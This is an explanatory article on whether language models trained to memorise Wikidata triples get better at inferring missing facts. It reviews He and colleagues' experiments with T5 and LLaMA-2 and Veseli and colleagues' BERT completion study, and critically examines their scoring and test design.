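# Does memorising more facts from a knowledge base make language models better at inferring missing ones?

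## Storing facts and inferring facts: the question and its terms

A knowledge base is a structured collection of facts that a computer can search. Wikidata, which volunteers edit as a companion to Wikipedia, holds more than a billion facts. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers can train such a model on the facts in a knowledge base until it gives many of them back on request. The model would be more useful still if it could also supply true facts that the knowledge base lacks. In the best-known test, *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that scores on missing facts did not rise as memorisation rose, contrary to the natural expectation that the two abilities grow together. How widely that result applies depends on what "memorising more" means and what counts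 as inference.

### Knowledge bases and their gaps

Each fact in a knowledge base is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject is an entity, which is a person, place, work or other thing with its own entry. The object is either another entity or a plain value such as a year. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge base as a finite set of such triples. People call the same set a knowledge graph when they draw the entities as points and the relations as arrows between them.

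No general knowledge base is complete. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with a small base about scientists that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. She also held Russian and French citizenship, so the base contains a third of the true triples for that subject and relation. Facts are missing because the websites and books that editors use are themselves incomplete, and some sources exist only in print. Programs that extract facts from text also miss many of them (the best found about 75% on a popular benchmark), and volunteers have limited time.

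Knowledge bases often lack even basic facts. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined the Wikidata entries of 6.5 million people as of 6 August 2026 and found that 63.86% had no birthplace and 61.74% had no citizenship. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) reports that Google found similar gaps in Freebase, an earlier knowledge base, where 71% of people lacked a birthplace and 75% a nationality. Kronk's statistical tests also ruled out that the gaps in Wikidata are purely random, so a pattern that holds among people whose facts are recorded may hold less well among the rest.

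Most large knowledge bases operate under the open-world assumption, which treats an absent triple as unknown rather than false. A missing fact is a true triple that is absent from the base used for training. Someone has to confirm that it is true using a source outside that base before it can serve as a test question.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal that a language model might serve as a knowledge base dates from 2019. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models trained only on text by giving them sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counting how often the right word came first. The larger version of Google's model BERT averaged 32.3% over 41 Wikidata relations. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. Petroni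 and colleagues cautioned that BERT might owe its score to words that often occur together. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) then trained models directly on Wikidata statements. They required a model to store a large number of facts about many entities and to answer questions about them in varied wording. One of their models reproduced 90% of 10 million statements. They were studying storage, so they tested models on the same statements used in training, and neither study asked a model for a fact that the knowledge base lacked.

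### Training on triples and scoring the answers

He and colleagues turn each triple into a line of text with three labels. For one Munich museum the input reads "Subject: Palaeontological Museum, Munich. Relation: architect. Object:" and the right continuation is "Leonhard Romeis". The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces a quantity known as the loss,

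L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the right object. Suppose, treating each name as one token, that the model gives "Leonhard" a probability of 0.5 and then "Romeis" a probability of 0.8. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.92. Small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers in which it holds whatever it has learned, push this towards zero. After enough epochs, or rounds of training, the model produces the name from the subject and relation alone.

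In the test, which uses the same format, a researcher gives the model a subject and a relation, and the model writes an object. The memorisation rate is the share of right answers on triples from the training data. The share of right answers on true triples that were not in the training data measures how well the model infers missing facts.

A language model with a high memorisation rate has stored the facts in some sense, but it may be unable to recall most of them when the wording changes. Heinzerling and Inui trained a model until it reproduced 98% of 200,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and "S died in O". When they reworded the birthplace statement as "S is from O", the model gave the right place in 20% of cases.

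There are two common scores for an answer. Exact match is 1 if the whole string is right and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that occur in the correct object, with recall R, the share of the correct object's words that occur in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the model answers "Romeis" in the museum example, exact match is 0. Precision is 1 and recall is ½, so F1 is about 0.67, which seems fair for a surname. But "Leonhard Schmidt", a different person, would still get an F1 of 0.5. So an average F1 of 40% does not mean 40% of the answers are right.

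Some right answers are also easy to guess. Petroni and colleagues calculated the accuracy of always naming the most common object of each relation. On their Wikidata facts, it was 22%, about two thirds of BERT's accuracy.

### Routes to a missing fact

If the training triples do not include the country where the children's author Astrid Lindgren was born, a model can still arrive at "Sweden" in quite different ways, and it gets the same score for each.

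A surface correlation is a regularity that lets a model guess the object from the subject's name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use Lindgren as an example because her name sounds Swedish. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, measured how much such guessing can contribute. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. When Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions in which the name gave the answer away, the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. A variant that received a numerical representation of the entity instead of its name lost less than one point, so the remaining questions were not simply harder. Name-based guessing does reach facts the model has never seen, so I would not dismiss it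 as cheating.

 It is a bet, though, and it fails on precisely the people whose names mislead.

Inverse inference means deriving (B, r′, A) from a stored fact (A, r, B), where r′ is the inverse of the relation r. For example, if Anna is the mother of Ben, then Ben is a child of Anna. The conclusion always follows, and a human reader would hardly count the two sentences as separate facts. But learning to produce "Ben" after "Anna" gives a model no practice in producing "Anna" after "Ben".

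Lindgren's country of birth also follows from two other facts, that she was born in Vimmerby and that Vimmerby is in Sweden. This is compositional inference, which joins (A, r₁, B) and (B, r₂, C) to get (A, r₃, C). The model needs both premises and has to find the link between them, here Vimmerby, which the question does not mention. When the model must give the answer immediately after "Object:", it cannot write the link down first, and researchers call such inference implicit. Some rules of this type are less reliable than others. He and colleagues illustrate a missing fact with Peter Handke's novel *The Goalie's Anxiety at the Penalty Kick*, whose author speaks German, so the book is presumably in German. The same reasoning would give the wrong language for the novels that Samuel Beckett wrote in French.

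Finally, the model may have read the answer. Most of these models are trained on a great deal of ordinary text before they are trained on any triples, and that text may well have included a fact that Wikidata lacks. The model would then be recalling the fact, but the scores would count it as inference. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, give the example of the video game *Pro Cycling Manager 2015*. BERT correctly named its developer, Cyanide, and since nothing in the title hints at that company, they conclude that the training text must have mentioned it. A model can also guess some facts from names, even if the training text never stated them. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts that were predictable despite being absent from the training text, and many are of a type that can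 be guessed from a name, such as the native language of Jean-Baptiste Say.

A correct answer alone does not show how the model reached it. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably rested on shallow cues, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. To isolate guessing, they asked about invented people, whom no training text can have described. Comparing a model's score before and after it trains on the triples also helps, because the earlier score should reflect anything it had already read.

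### Why memorisation might help, and why it might not

Deduction needs premises, and a model that has stored more triples has more of them. Suppose a model has stored a fraction m of all triples, each independently of the others. It then has the premise for an inverse inference in a fraction m of cases, and both premises for a two-step composition in a fraction m². When m rises from 0.6 to 0.8, m² rises from 0.36 to 0.64, so compositional inference should improve faster than memorisation if missing premises were the only obstacle. Inference from surface correlations should also improve, because each additional Italian speaker with an Italian name is another example of the link between name and language.

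The counterargument is that a model could memorise triples as a lookup table does, answering only the questions stored in it. The training loss covers only the training triples, so such a model would score perfectly, and nothing in the loss directly rewards connecting one fact with another. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with a setting that raises the pressure to memorise. As the pressure rose, small models did better on benchmark questions they had seen, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed flat. For the model DistilGPT2 on ARC, a set of school science questions, unseen accuracy was 0.436 at the lowest setting and 0.431 at the highest. These results show that memorisation can rise without improving accuracy on unseen questions, though the parallel is loose because science questions are not triples.

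*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) recounts how the older view that memorising is harmful lost ground once large networks proved able to fit even random labels and still do well on new data. In the paper's mathematical model, a hidden rule determines the labels of most training examples, and the rest have random labels. The random labels stand for facts that no rule can predict, such as the name of France's capital. A network with enough spare parameters can learn the rule and memorise the random labels at the same time. In simple networks, the training settings that are best for learning the rule may leave some facts unmemorised, but deeper networks largely avoid this trade-off.

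This weakens the case for expecting memorisation to harm inference, but it gives no reason to expect memorisation to help, because a coin toss carries no information about the rule. Wikidata is a different mixture, in which some triples follow from others, some are only likely given others, and many are as arbitrary as a coin toss.

### What "more memorisation" can mean

A model can memorise more facts because it is larger, trains for longer, sees more facts, or sees easier ones. The effect on inference may depend on the cause.

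Larger models have more capacity, meaning that they can store more factual information. Heinzerling and Inui found that, with a required accuracy of 80%, a model with 55 million parameters could store one million facts and one with 160 million parameters could store seven million. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, also reports that memorisation grows with scale. This extra capacity could help or hinder inference. A large model has room to store each fact separately, so it gains less than a small model from replacing many facts with one regularity. Larger models may also retain more of the text from their earlier training, which can raise their scores on missing facts without any inference.

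Longer training adds epochs but keeps the model and the triples the same. The model becomes more reliable at recalling facts it had only partly learned, but it gets no new facts to infer from. Once it has learned the common patterns, later epochs may mostly teach it the odd facts that fit no pattern, which are the least likely to help it infer other facts.

Showing a model more facts adds premises and examples, but it can also lower the memorisation rate. "More memorisation" can therefore mean either a higher rate or a larger number of stored facts. In Heinzerling and Inui's experiments, a model with 125 million parameters memorised 95% of one million triples but only 79% of five million, so the rate fell while the number of stored facts rose from 0.95 million to almost 4 million.

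The kind of fact matters because some facts are far more predictable than others. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a finding that models memorise data more easily when it has lower entropy, meaning that it is less varied and surprising. A person's native language has a short list of likely answers, which the person's name usually narrows further, while the developer of a video game could be any of thousands of companies. A model can therefore reach a high memorisation rate on native languages partly by using the same patterns that let it infer the missing ones. Memorisation and inference would then rise together across kinds of fact even if storing more facts did nothing for inference.

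## Training models on 46 million Wikidata facts

He et al. varied model size and length of training, two of the four factors that can raise memorisation. They trained a smaller and a larger version of two families of model and tested each model repeatedly during training. The number of facts stayed at 46 million triples, so the results are evidence about those two factors but not about the effect of training on more facts. The kind of fact varied only in the test questions.

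### The triples and the models

The triples come from a January 2022 snapshot of Wikidata. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes the preparation in more detail than the 2025 paper. The researchers removed web links, images, geographical coordinates and every subject without a Wikipedia page. Where a subject and relation had several objects, they kept one at random. If Wikidata lists four children for a person, the training data names only one. This gave every training question a single answer, but it causes problems in the inference tests.

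The remaining triples cover 10.5 million entities and 2,157 relations, but they are spread very unevenly. More than 4 million entities appear only once or twice, and about 500 relations appear ten times or fewer. The most common 5% of relations, about 108 of them, account for 40.8 million triples, or nearly nine in ten. A model's overall memorisation rate therefore mostly reflects how well it memorises triples with those relations.

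The smaller models were Google's T5-base and T5-large, with about 220 million and 770 million parameters. The larger ones were Meta's LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-2-13b, with about 7 billion and 13 billion. T5 has an encoder, which processes the whole question in both directions, and a decoder, which generates the answer. LLaMA-2 has only a decoder and processes text from left to right. He and colleagues preferred these models to newer ones because they had been trained on less text, so their correct answers were less likely to come from pretraining. All four had still been pretrained on large amounts of text before being trained on any triples.

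### Importance sampling

Training on 46 million triples is slow. A single epoch took about 15 hours for T5-base on two graphics processors, although it covered less than a third of the triples. To get more out of each epoch, He and colleagues used importance sampling, which shows the model hard examples more often than easy ones. It works as follows:

1. Give every triple a weight of one million.
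2. At the start of an epoch, draw 30% of the triples, about 13.8 million, with chances proportional to their weights.
3. Run the model on these triples and calculate the loss for each.
4. Replace the weight of each drawn triple with its loss.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, then return to step 2.

The loss on a triple is usually a small number, so a starting weight of one million makes unseen triples far more likely to be sampled than the others. If no triple comes up twice in an epoch, the first three epochs cover 90% of the data and the fourth covers the rest. After that, each triple's weight is its most recent loss, so a triple with a loss of 2 is weighted twenty times as heavily as one with a loss of 0.1. These weights can go out of date, because a triple that the model once got right keeps its low weight until it next comes up, even if the model has since forgotten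 it.

Importance sampling sped up memorisation in a trial with T5-base on 426,000 triples. The model reached a score of 95% after about 32,000 steps, compared with about 50,000 under ordinary training. He and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the comparison on the full data, so the method's effect on inference there is unknown.

The model soon reaches a low loss on triples that follow a common pattern, because it can predict them from the pattern. Importance sampling then increasingly shifts training towards exceptions and arbitrary facts, which do little for inference. The training method could therefore explain some of the gap between memorisation and inference in this experiment.

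Each epoch covered 30% of the data, so the models saw each fact fewer times than the number of epochs. The T5 models trained for 50 epochs, equivalent to 15 full passes through the triples, and the LLaMA-2 models trained for 20, equivalent to six.

### How much the models stored

To measure memorisation, He and colleagues asked each model for the objects of 10,000 randomly chosen training triples. LLaMA-2-13b finished with an F1 of 81.64% and T5-large with 63.07%. T5-base did worse than T5-large, and LLaMA-2-7b came close to LLaMA-2-13b.

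He and colleagues conclude from the small difference between the LLaMA-2 models that 7 billion parameters are enough for these facts and that 13 billion bring little benefit. The evidence for this is thin, because both models were still improving when training ended. The researchers planned to stop early if exact match passed 96% or if a model went several epochs without improving, but none of the four models met either condition. Two models can learn at the same pace for six epochs and diverge later, when the smaller one reaches its capacity. T5-base had scored about 95% on the trial's 426,000 triples, but on the full data it stayed below T5-large's 63%.

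Rare facts were harder for every model. He et al. compared triples containing the most common 5% of entities or relations with triples containing the rarest 15%. Each set had 1,000 triples, except the rare-relation set, because only 663 existed. T5-large did better than T5-base on both common and rare facts, especially on rare relations. LLaMA-2-13b had no clear advantage over LLaMA-2-7b on either.

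Their two examples suggest one reason for the gap between common and rare relations. For the common relation "instance of", the example triple gives "Town hall" for Linlithgow Burgh Halls. The answer is almost in the name, and the model can learn from millions of other triples what kind of answer the relation takes. For the rare relation "external auditor", the example triple links an Australian government department to the Australian National Audit Office. Each relation in the rare set occurs only once or twice in the training data, so the model has almost nothing to learn a pattern from. The higher score on common relations probably comes partly from guessing and partly from better storage.

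### Questions in ordinary language

Storing more facts did help when He and colleagues asked about those facts in ordinary English. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues made from Wikidata triples, with an emphasis on little-known entities. For example, the triple (Binary, author, Michael Crichton) becomes "Who is the author of Binary?"

During each model's training on triples, He and colleagues saved copies at different points. They then briefly trained each copy on 11,400 PopQA questions with their answers and tested it on the remaining 2,900. They also tested the same copies on the PopQA facts in the original triple format.

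Models trained on Wikidata triples did clearly better than models without that training, and models that could recall more of the triples also answered more of the questions. The scores were still low. Judging by the graphs, they stay below about 30% for T5 and 60% for LLaMA-2.

This result is useful because a model's knowledge has little value if the model can produce it in only one fixed format. Heinzerling and Inui's model could not give most of its stored birthplaces once the wording changed, and practice on the 11,400 PopQA questions seems to overcome part of that problem. But nearly all the PopQA facts were in the training triples, so the test measures whether a model can recall stored facts when the wording changes, and the gain is not evidence that it can infer missing ones.

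Recall remains imperfect in much larger models too. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* reports that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95–98% of the facts in its test but fail to recall 26–34% of them when they answer directly. When the models can think first, they fail on 11–12%. He and colleagues' models had to answer directly in every test, so they may have failed to recall some facts they had stored.

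### The 350 missing facts

The best-known result comes from 350 true triples that Wikidata lacked, for which people working with Veseli and colleagues had supplied the correct objects. One triple gives Västerås, a Swedish city, as the headquarters location of Tidö Castle. Every model had been trained on other triples about the castle and on other headquarters locations, because He and colleagues required each subject and relation to appear somewhere in the training data. Where several answers were acceptable, they scored the model's answer against each and kept the highest F1.

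All four models scored higher after training on triples than before, but their scores did not keep rising as they memorised more. The LLaMA-2 models did worse than the T5 models. He and colleagues conclude that the amount of knowledge a model has learned "may not be the key factor" in how well it infers missing facts. The data would not support a much stronger claim.

One difficulty is that the models already achieved most of their best scores before they saw any triples. He and colleagues give the results only as graphs, on which the T5 scores lie between roughly 35% and 50% and the LLaMA-2 scores between roughly 36% and 44%. Both ranges include the models' scores before training on the triples, so T5 started with at least 70% of its best score and LLaMA-2 with at least 80%. Most of what this test measures is therefore knowledge from earlier training or skill at guessing.

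The first gain is hard to interpret as well, because He and colleagues prompted the models differently before and after training. Before training, T5 received the unfinished sentence "The headquarter of Tidö Castle is in", and LLaMA-2 received the same words between the labels "Question" and "Answer". After training, both models received the subject and relation in the format used millions of times during training.

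The change of format can raise the score even if the model has learned no new facts. Suppose an untrained model answers "It is in Västerås, Sweden". The answer is right, but only one of its five words occurs in the correct object. Precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so F1 is

2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33.

Training on triples teaches a model to answer with just a name, and "Västerås" alone scores 1. A fairer baseline would be a model trained briefly on triples about unrelated entities, enough to learn the format but not the facts. Without that comparison, the first gain could come from the format, the facts or both.

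The flat stretch after the first gain does not have this problem, since the format no longer changes, but it rests on a small test. With 350 questions and an average near 40%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Comparing a model with itself on the same questions is more precise, but a slow gain of two or three points would still be easy to miss. The graphs therefore rule out a large improvement as memorisation increases, but not a small one.

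### Inverse questions

He and colleagues also made two larger tests in which the missing fact follows from facts in the training data. For inverse inference they chose seven pairs of relations and drew 150 triples for each, which gave 1,050 questions. The pairs were:

- father and child
- mother and child
- capital and "capital of"
- "part of" and "has part"
- country and "contains"
- sibling and sibling
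- "shares border with" and itself

In every case the training data contained the original triple but not the reversed one.

As training went on, the models became better at recalling the original triples, but their scores on the reversed ones hardly changed. He et al. take this as a sign that language models memorise well but handle inversion badly.

However, many of the questions are unsuitable for showing that. For example, the Palaeontological Museum in Munich has Germany as its country. Reversing the triple gives the question "Germany, contains", and only the name of this museum counts as correct. Wikidata has many thousands of entries for things in Germany. A model could store and correctly reverse them all and still have no way to identify the one the test required. If there were 10,000 to choose from, it would be right once in 10,000 attempts. This pair of relations supplies 150 of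 the 1,050 questions, so even perfect inference could hardly score above 86% overall.

Most of the other pairs have a milder form of the same problem. A person can have several children or siblings, a country usually has several neighbours and most things have more than one part. Only "capital of" nearly always has a single answer.

Keeping one object at random makes matters worse. Johann Sebastian Bach had several sons. Suppose the training data kept Wilhelm Friedemann Bach as the object of (Johann Sebastian Bach, child) and also contained the triple (Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach, father, Johann Sebastian Bach). The reverse of that second triple is absent from the training data, so by the published rule it can become a test question, "Johann Sebastian Bach, child", with the expected answer "Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach". A model that has memorised its training data will answer "Wilhelm Friedemann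 Bach", which is true, but will get an F1 of 0.29 for the shared surname.

On a question like this, better memorisation makes the expected answer less likely. The number of such questions is unknown, but Wikidata has enough families with several children for this to matter. The models could therefore be making some correct inferences that the flat curve doesn't show. The conclusion that models struggle with inversion is probably still right, because experiments where each question has only one correct answer have found the same weakness, known as the reversal curse.

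### Compositional questions

To test compositional inference, He and colleagues wrote eight rules and drew 150 examples of each, making 1,200 questions. Four rules infer the country of a person's birth, death or burial, or of a work's publication, from the place where it happened and the country that place is in. Two infer a work's language from the languages its author or performer uses. The last two infer that a father's father is a grandfather and that a mother's mother is a grandmother. For each question, both premises had to be in the training data and the conclusion had to be absent.

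Training on triples raised these scores more clearly than the inverse ones. But the improvement levelled off while the models were still getting better at recalling the premises. He et al. describe this as a threshold beyond which memorising more "may not help".

The models were still recalling more premises, so missing premises cannot be the only obstacle. They may also have trouble joining two premises without writing down the link between them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. With 100 or more facts, those models recalled at least 98% of the facts they had trained on but answered at most 18% of the questions that chained them.

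The published scores are separate averages for the first premise, the second premise and the conclusion, so they do not show how often a model recalled both premises but failed to combine them. Suppose a model recalls each premise in 60% of cases. It might recall both in 60% of cases, if they are the same cases, or in as few as 20%. If it reached the right conclusion in 20% of cases, it would have failed to combine the premises two times out of three with the larger overlap, and never with the smaller one. A more useful figure would be the share of right conclusions among questions for which the model recalls both premises.

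Another problem is that the derived relations may not appear in the training data at all. The rules require the conclusion to be absent, but they do not require its relation to be present. Wikidata appears to have no relation called "grandfather". According to its page for *kinship to subject (P1039)*, editors record less usual family ties by entering the person under the general relation "relative" and adding a note that says what kind of relative they are. If "grandfather" never occurs in the triples, training on them cannot teach a model what to write after "Relation: grandfather. Object:". The model has to use what it learned about the word in earlier training and apply it in a format where it has never seen the word.

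The same may be true of "grandmother" and of the relations for the country of birth, death, burial and publication, since Wikidata normally records only the place, from which the country can be inferred. That would leave "language of work or name", which Wikidata does use, as the only derived relation the models were trained on. It accounts for 300 of the 1,200 questions, but these are a weak test of inference because a model can often guess a book's language from its title without using the author.

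The scoring can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Charles Darwin's father was Robert Darwin, and Robert's father was Erasmus Darwin, so the rule makes "Erasmus Darwin" the expected answer to "Charles Darwin, grandfather". If the model ignores the unfamiliar relation and names the father, "Robert Darwin" matches one of the two words and gets an F1 of 0.5. If it answers "Josiah Wedgwood", Darwin's grandfather on his mother's side, it gets 0 even though the answer is correct.

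Shared surnames could therefore raise the scores for grandfathers without any inference. The more fathers a model learns, the more of these half-right answers it can give. Scores for countries would not benefit in this way, but countries are easy to guess from names. An average over all eight rules mixes these effects, so separate results for each rule would be much easier to interpret.

### Whether larger models are worse

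He and colleagues write that larger models like LLaMA-2 performed worse on the 350 missing facts than smaller ones like T5. The two families differ in many ways besides size, so these scores alone don't show that larger models are worse at inference.

| | T5-base and T5-large | LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-2-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 220 million and 770 million | about 7 billion and 13 billion |
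| Design | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Earlier training | mainly restoring deleted stretches of text | predicting the next token |
| Method of adjusting parameters | AdaFactor | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Epochs on the triples | 50 | 20 |
| Equivalent full passes | 15 | 6 |

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was a hundred times higher for T5. The steps themselves may have differed by less, because the two methods of adjusting the parameters use the rate differently. T5 also processed two and a half times as many examples. Any of these differences could affect how a model answers questions about missing facts.

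A model's design alone can considerably affect how well it learns facts. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) describes training models on 12,290 facts from the "Did you know" entries on Wikipedia's front page. Models that read only from left to right, as LLaMA-2 does, were 23% less accurate at recalling them than models that read in both directions. LLaMA-2 still memorised more than T5 in He and colleagues' experiment, so its greater size or richer earlier training must have outweighed any such handicap, though this may not be true for inference.

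Comparing two models of the same family is a better test of the effect of size. T5-large has about three and a half times as many parameters as T5-base, and LLaMA-2-13b has nearly twice as many as LLaMA-2-7b. The larger model was not significantly better at inferring missing facts in either family. He and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, and they also report no consistent harm from size.

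Even these pairs differ in more than size. The larger model in each pair trained in smaller batches, so it received nearly twice as many parameter updates over the same number of epochs. T5-large also ran at a lower numerical precision than T5-base. But the models in each pair had the same design, earlier training and learning rate, and in these comparisons the larger models were no longer at a disadvantage.

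Other evidence makes it unlikely that LLaMA-2 scored low because of its size. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured how well 31 models recalled facts from their ordinary training and found that larger models did better. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Many of the 350 facts may have been in the text used to train the models before they were trained on any triples, and a larger model should have an advantage on those facts.

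One possibility is that a model forgets some of what it knew before when it trains for a long time on nothing but triples. He and colleagues checked for this in T5 by testing it on FreebaseQA, a set of general knowledge questions, after further training on similar questions. Exact match was slightly higher for models that had trained on Wikidata than for those that had not: 23.75% against 21.22% for T5-base, and 26.35% against 25.83% for T5-large. So T5 had not lost its general knowledge. They report no such check for LLaMA-2, where it would be more useful because that family did worse on missing facts.

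The gap between T5 and LLaMA-2 is also fairly small. On a test of 350 questions, the highest T5 score on the graph is about 50% and the highest LLaMA-2 score is about 44%. The gap may be real, but it is weak evidence that size harms inference, because the two families differ in so many other ways.

### Replications and later work

No published study appears to have replicated the missing-fact tests. He et al. call their work on inference preliminary and planned to include newer models such as LLaMA-3.

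The closest later experiment, in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), is about memorisation. The paper cites the earlier version of the study for its observation that small changes in a question can alter a model's answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues trained seven models, with 137 million to 3 billion parameters, on ordinary web text from which they had removed passages mentioning the test facts. They inserted 28,108 Wikidata triples into this text as simple sentences, repeating each from 10 to 10,000 times. They then asked the models questions with four possible answers and recorded which answer each model rated most probable.

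Recall improved with repetition up to a point and then fell, eventually below that of models that had never seen the facts. Lv and colleagues describe the curve with the formula

P(F) = a · Fᵇ · e^(−cF),

where P is the share of facts recalled, F is the number of repetitions, and a, b and c are constants estimated for each model. The power Fᵇ represents the benefit of repetition and the exponential term the damage from too much of it. Recall peaks at F = b/c. Larger models recalled more facts at the same number of repetitions, but they reached their peak sooner.

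This suggests another way the same training schedule could suit a smaller model better than a larger one. It probably does not explain the LLaMA-2 scores, though, because those models saw each triple about six times on average, fewer than the lowest number of repetitions Lv and colleagues tried, and their memorisation was still rising when training stopped. Lv and colleagues also write that too much repetition harms generalisation, but their questions covered only facts they had inserted into the text, so their experiment does not show whether inference of missing facts would have peaked at the same point, earlier or not at all.

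## Completing Wikidata with BERT and GPT-3

The 350 missing facts come from a March 2023 study by Veseli and colleagues, who wanted to know how many facts BERT could add to Wikidata at an acceptable level of accuracy. They checked a sample of BERT's most confident predictions, which He and colleagues later reused. The sample served its original purpose well, but it is much less suited to showing whether stored facts help a model infer new ones.

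### Sampling beyond famous subjects

The 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues used only subjects with a Wikipedia page, and Wikipedia makes up most of the text BERT was trained on. Veseli and colleagues kept the same 41 relations but randomly sampled up to 100,000 subjects per relation from Wikidata. Their data set, WD-Known, has about 4 million facts, compared with 34,000 in the earlier test. When a subject has several correct objects, WD-Known includes them all, so a model gets credit for naming any of them.

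They measure recall at 90% precision. They sort BERT's answers from most to least probable and go down the list for as long as at least 90% of the answers so far are right. If the first 200 answers to 1,000 questions include 180 right ones and precision then falls below 90%, recall is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. The threshold is strict because people who maintain knowledge bases expect high accuracy. Google reportedly never put its automatically built Knowledge Vault into service, partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

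On the older test, BERT recovered 86% of producers, 64% of developers and 60% of capitals at this precision. On WD-Known, it recovered 3%, 4% and 1%. The drop for native languages was small, from 68% to 61%. A person's name is an equally good clue to their native language whether they are famous or obscure, but a model has to learn who makes a product from text that mentions it, and little is written about obscure products.

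Some of the low scores have more mundane causes. BERT fills a gap with a single token, and 47% of the objects in WD-Known need more than one. It also scored zero on citizenship, partly because it answered "German" where Wikidata has "Germany", or completed "Albert Einstein is a ___ citizen" with "local". After further training on citizenship facts alone, it reached 23%. For producers, the researchers also added the missing names to BERT's vocabulary so that it could write "Xiaomi" instead of stopping at "Xiao", which raised recall from 3% to 15%.

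### The human check

Recorded facts cannot show how well a model fills real gaps, so Veseli and colleagues also tested BERT on seven relations, using subjects for which Wikidata had no object. They drew 10,000 such subjects for each relation and kept only predictions whose probability exceeded the cut-off that had produced 90% precision on recorded facts. They then sampled 50 of these predictions for each relation, 350 in total.

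Paid workers looked up each prediction on the web and rated it true, plausible, unknown, implausible or false, giving a link and a passage to support the rating. The researchers also rated all 350 predictions and wrote down the correct objects. The two groups agreed on 94% of the predictions when "true" and "plausible" were counted as right and the other ratings as wrong.

| Relation | Gaps where BERT was confident | Predictions rated right | Rated true, with evidence | Subjects with an English Wikipedia page |
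|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 28% | 90% | 52% | 8% |
| Native language | 86% | 82% | 48% | 16% |
| Spoken language | 77% | 82% | 46% | 28% |
| Headquarters | 8% | 82% | 34% | 26% |
| Language of film | 37% | 76% | 56% | 32% |
| Developer | 2% | 62% | 50% | 74% |
| Producer | 0.8% | 22% | 20% | 10% |

The cut-off should have given an accuracy of about 90% for every relation, but only citizenship reached that level, and accuracy for producers was 22%. So a model can be much less accurate on missing facts than on recorded ones, even when it is equally confident about both. This fits Kronk's finding that the gaps in Wikidata are not purely random.

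The ratings are also somewhat generous. Of the 350 predictions, 248 count as right, but 95 of those were only plausible. BERT predicted, for example, that the Canadian football player Marcus Adams is a native English speaker. English is a sensible guess, but his Wikipedia page never mentions his native language. A rater who accepts the prediction is probably relying on the same clues as BERT, so the rating is only weak evidence that the prediction is true.

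For some relations the potential gains were still very large. Wikidata had no native language for 7.9 million people. BERT made high-confidence predictions for 86% of them, and 82% of the predictions checked were correct, which gives about 5.6 million new facts, 21 times as many as Wikidata already had. Only 50 predictions were checked, so the true figure could be from 4.8 to 6.3 million. The same calculation gives 363 new facts for developers and 55 for producers. Native language, spoken language and citizenship account for more than 99% of the 11.2 million facts that BERT could have added across all seven relations.

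### Generalisation or retrieval

Veseli and colleagues then asked whether BERT had seen these facts in training or inferred them. As a rough test, they counted how many subjects had an English Wikipedia page, since BERT's training text probably contained little about the others. Only 8% of the people in the citizenship sample had a page, yet 90% of the answers were right. BERT also correctly gave Lima as the headquarters of Universal de Televisión Perú and Italian as the language of the film *Il mio paese*, but both names contain clues to the answer.

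By contrast, nothing in the title *Final Fantasy VII* points to its developer, Square, but the game's Wikipedia page names the company in almost the same words as BERT's answer. For developers, 74% of the subjects had a Wikipedia page and 62% of BERT's answers were right. Producers are about as hard to guess, but only 10% of the subjects had a page and 22% of the answers were right. Veseli and colleagues conclude that BERT can both generalise and retrieve, but that how much each contributes remains unclear.

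Their figures are enough to calculate a minimum for BERT's accuracy on subjects without a page. In the citizenship sample, 45 of the 50 answers were right and only four people had a page. Even if BERT was right about all four, it was also right about 41 of the other 46, or 89%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 79% for native language, 76% for headquarters, 75% for spoken language and 65% for the language of a film. For developers the minimum is zero, because 37 subjects had a page and only 31 answers were right, so all the right answers could have come from reading.

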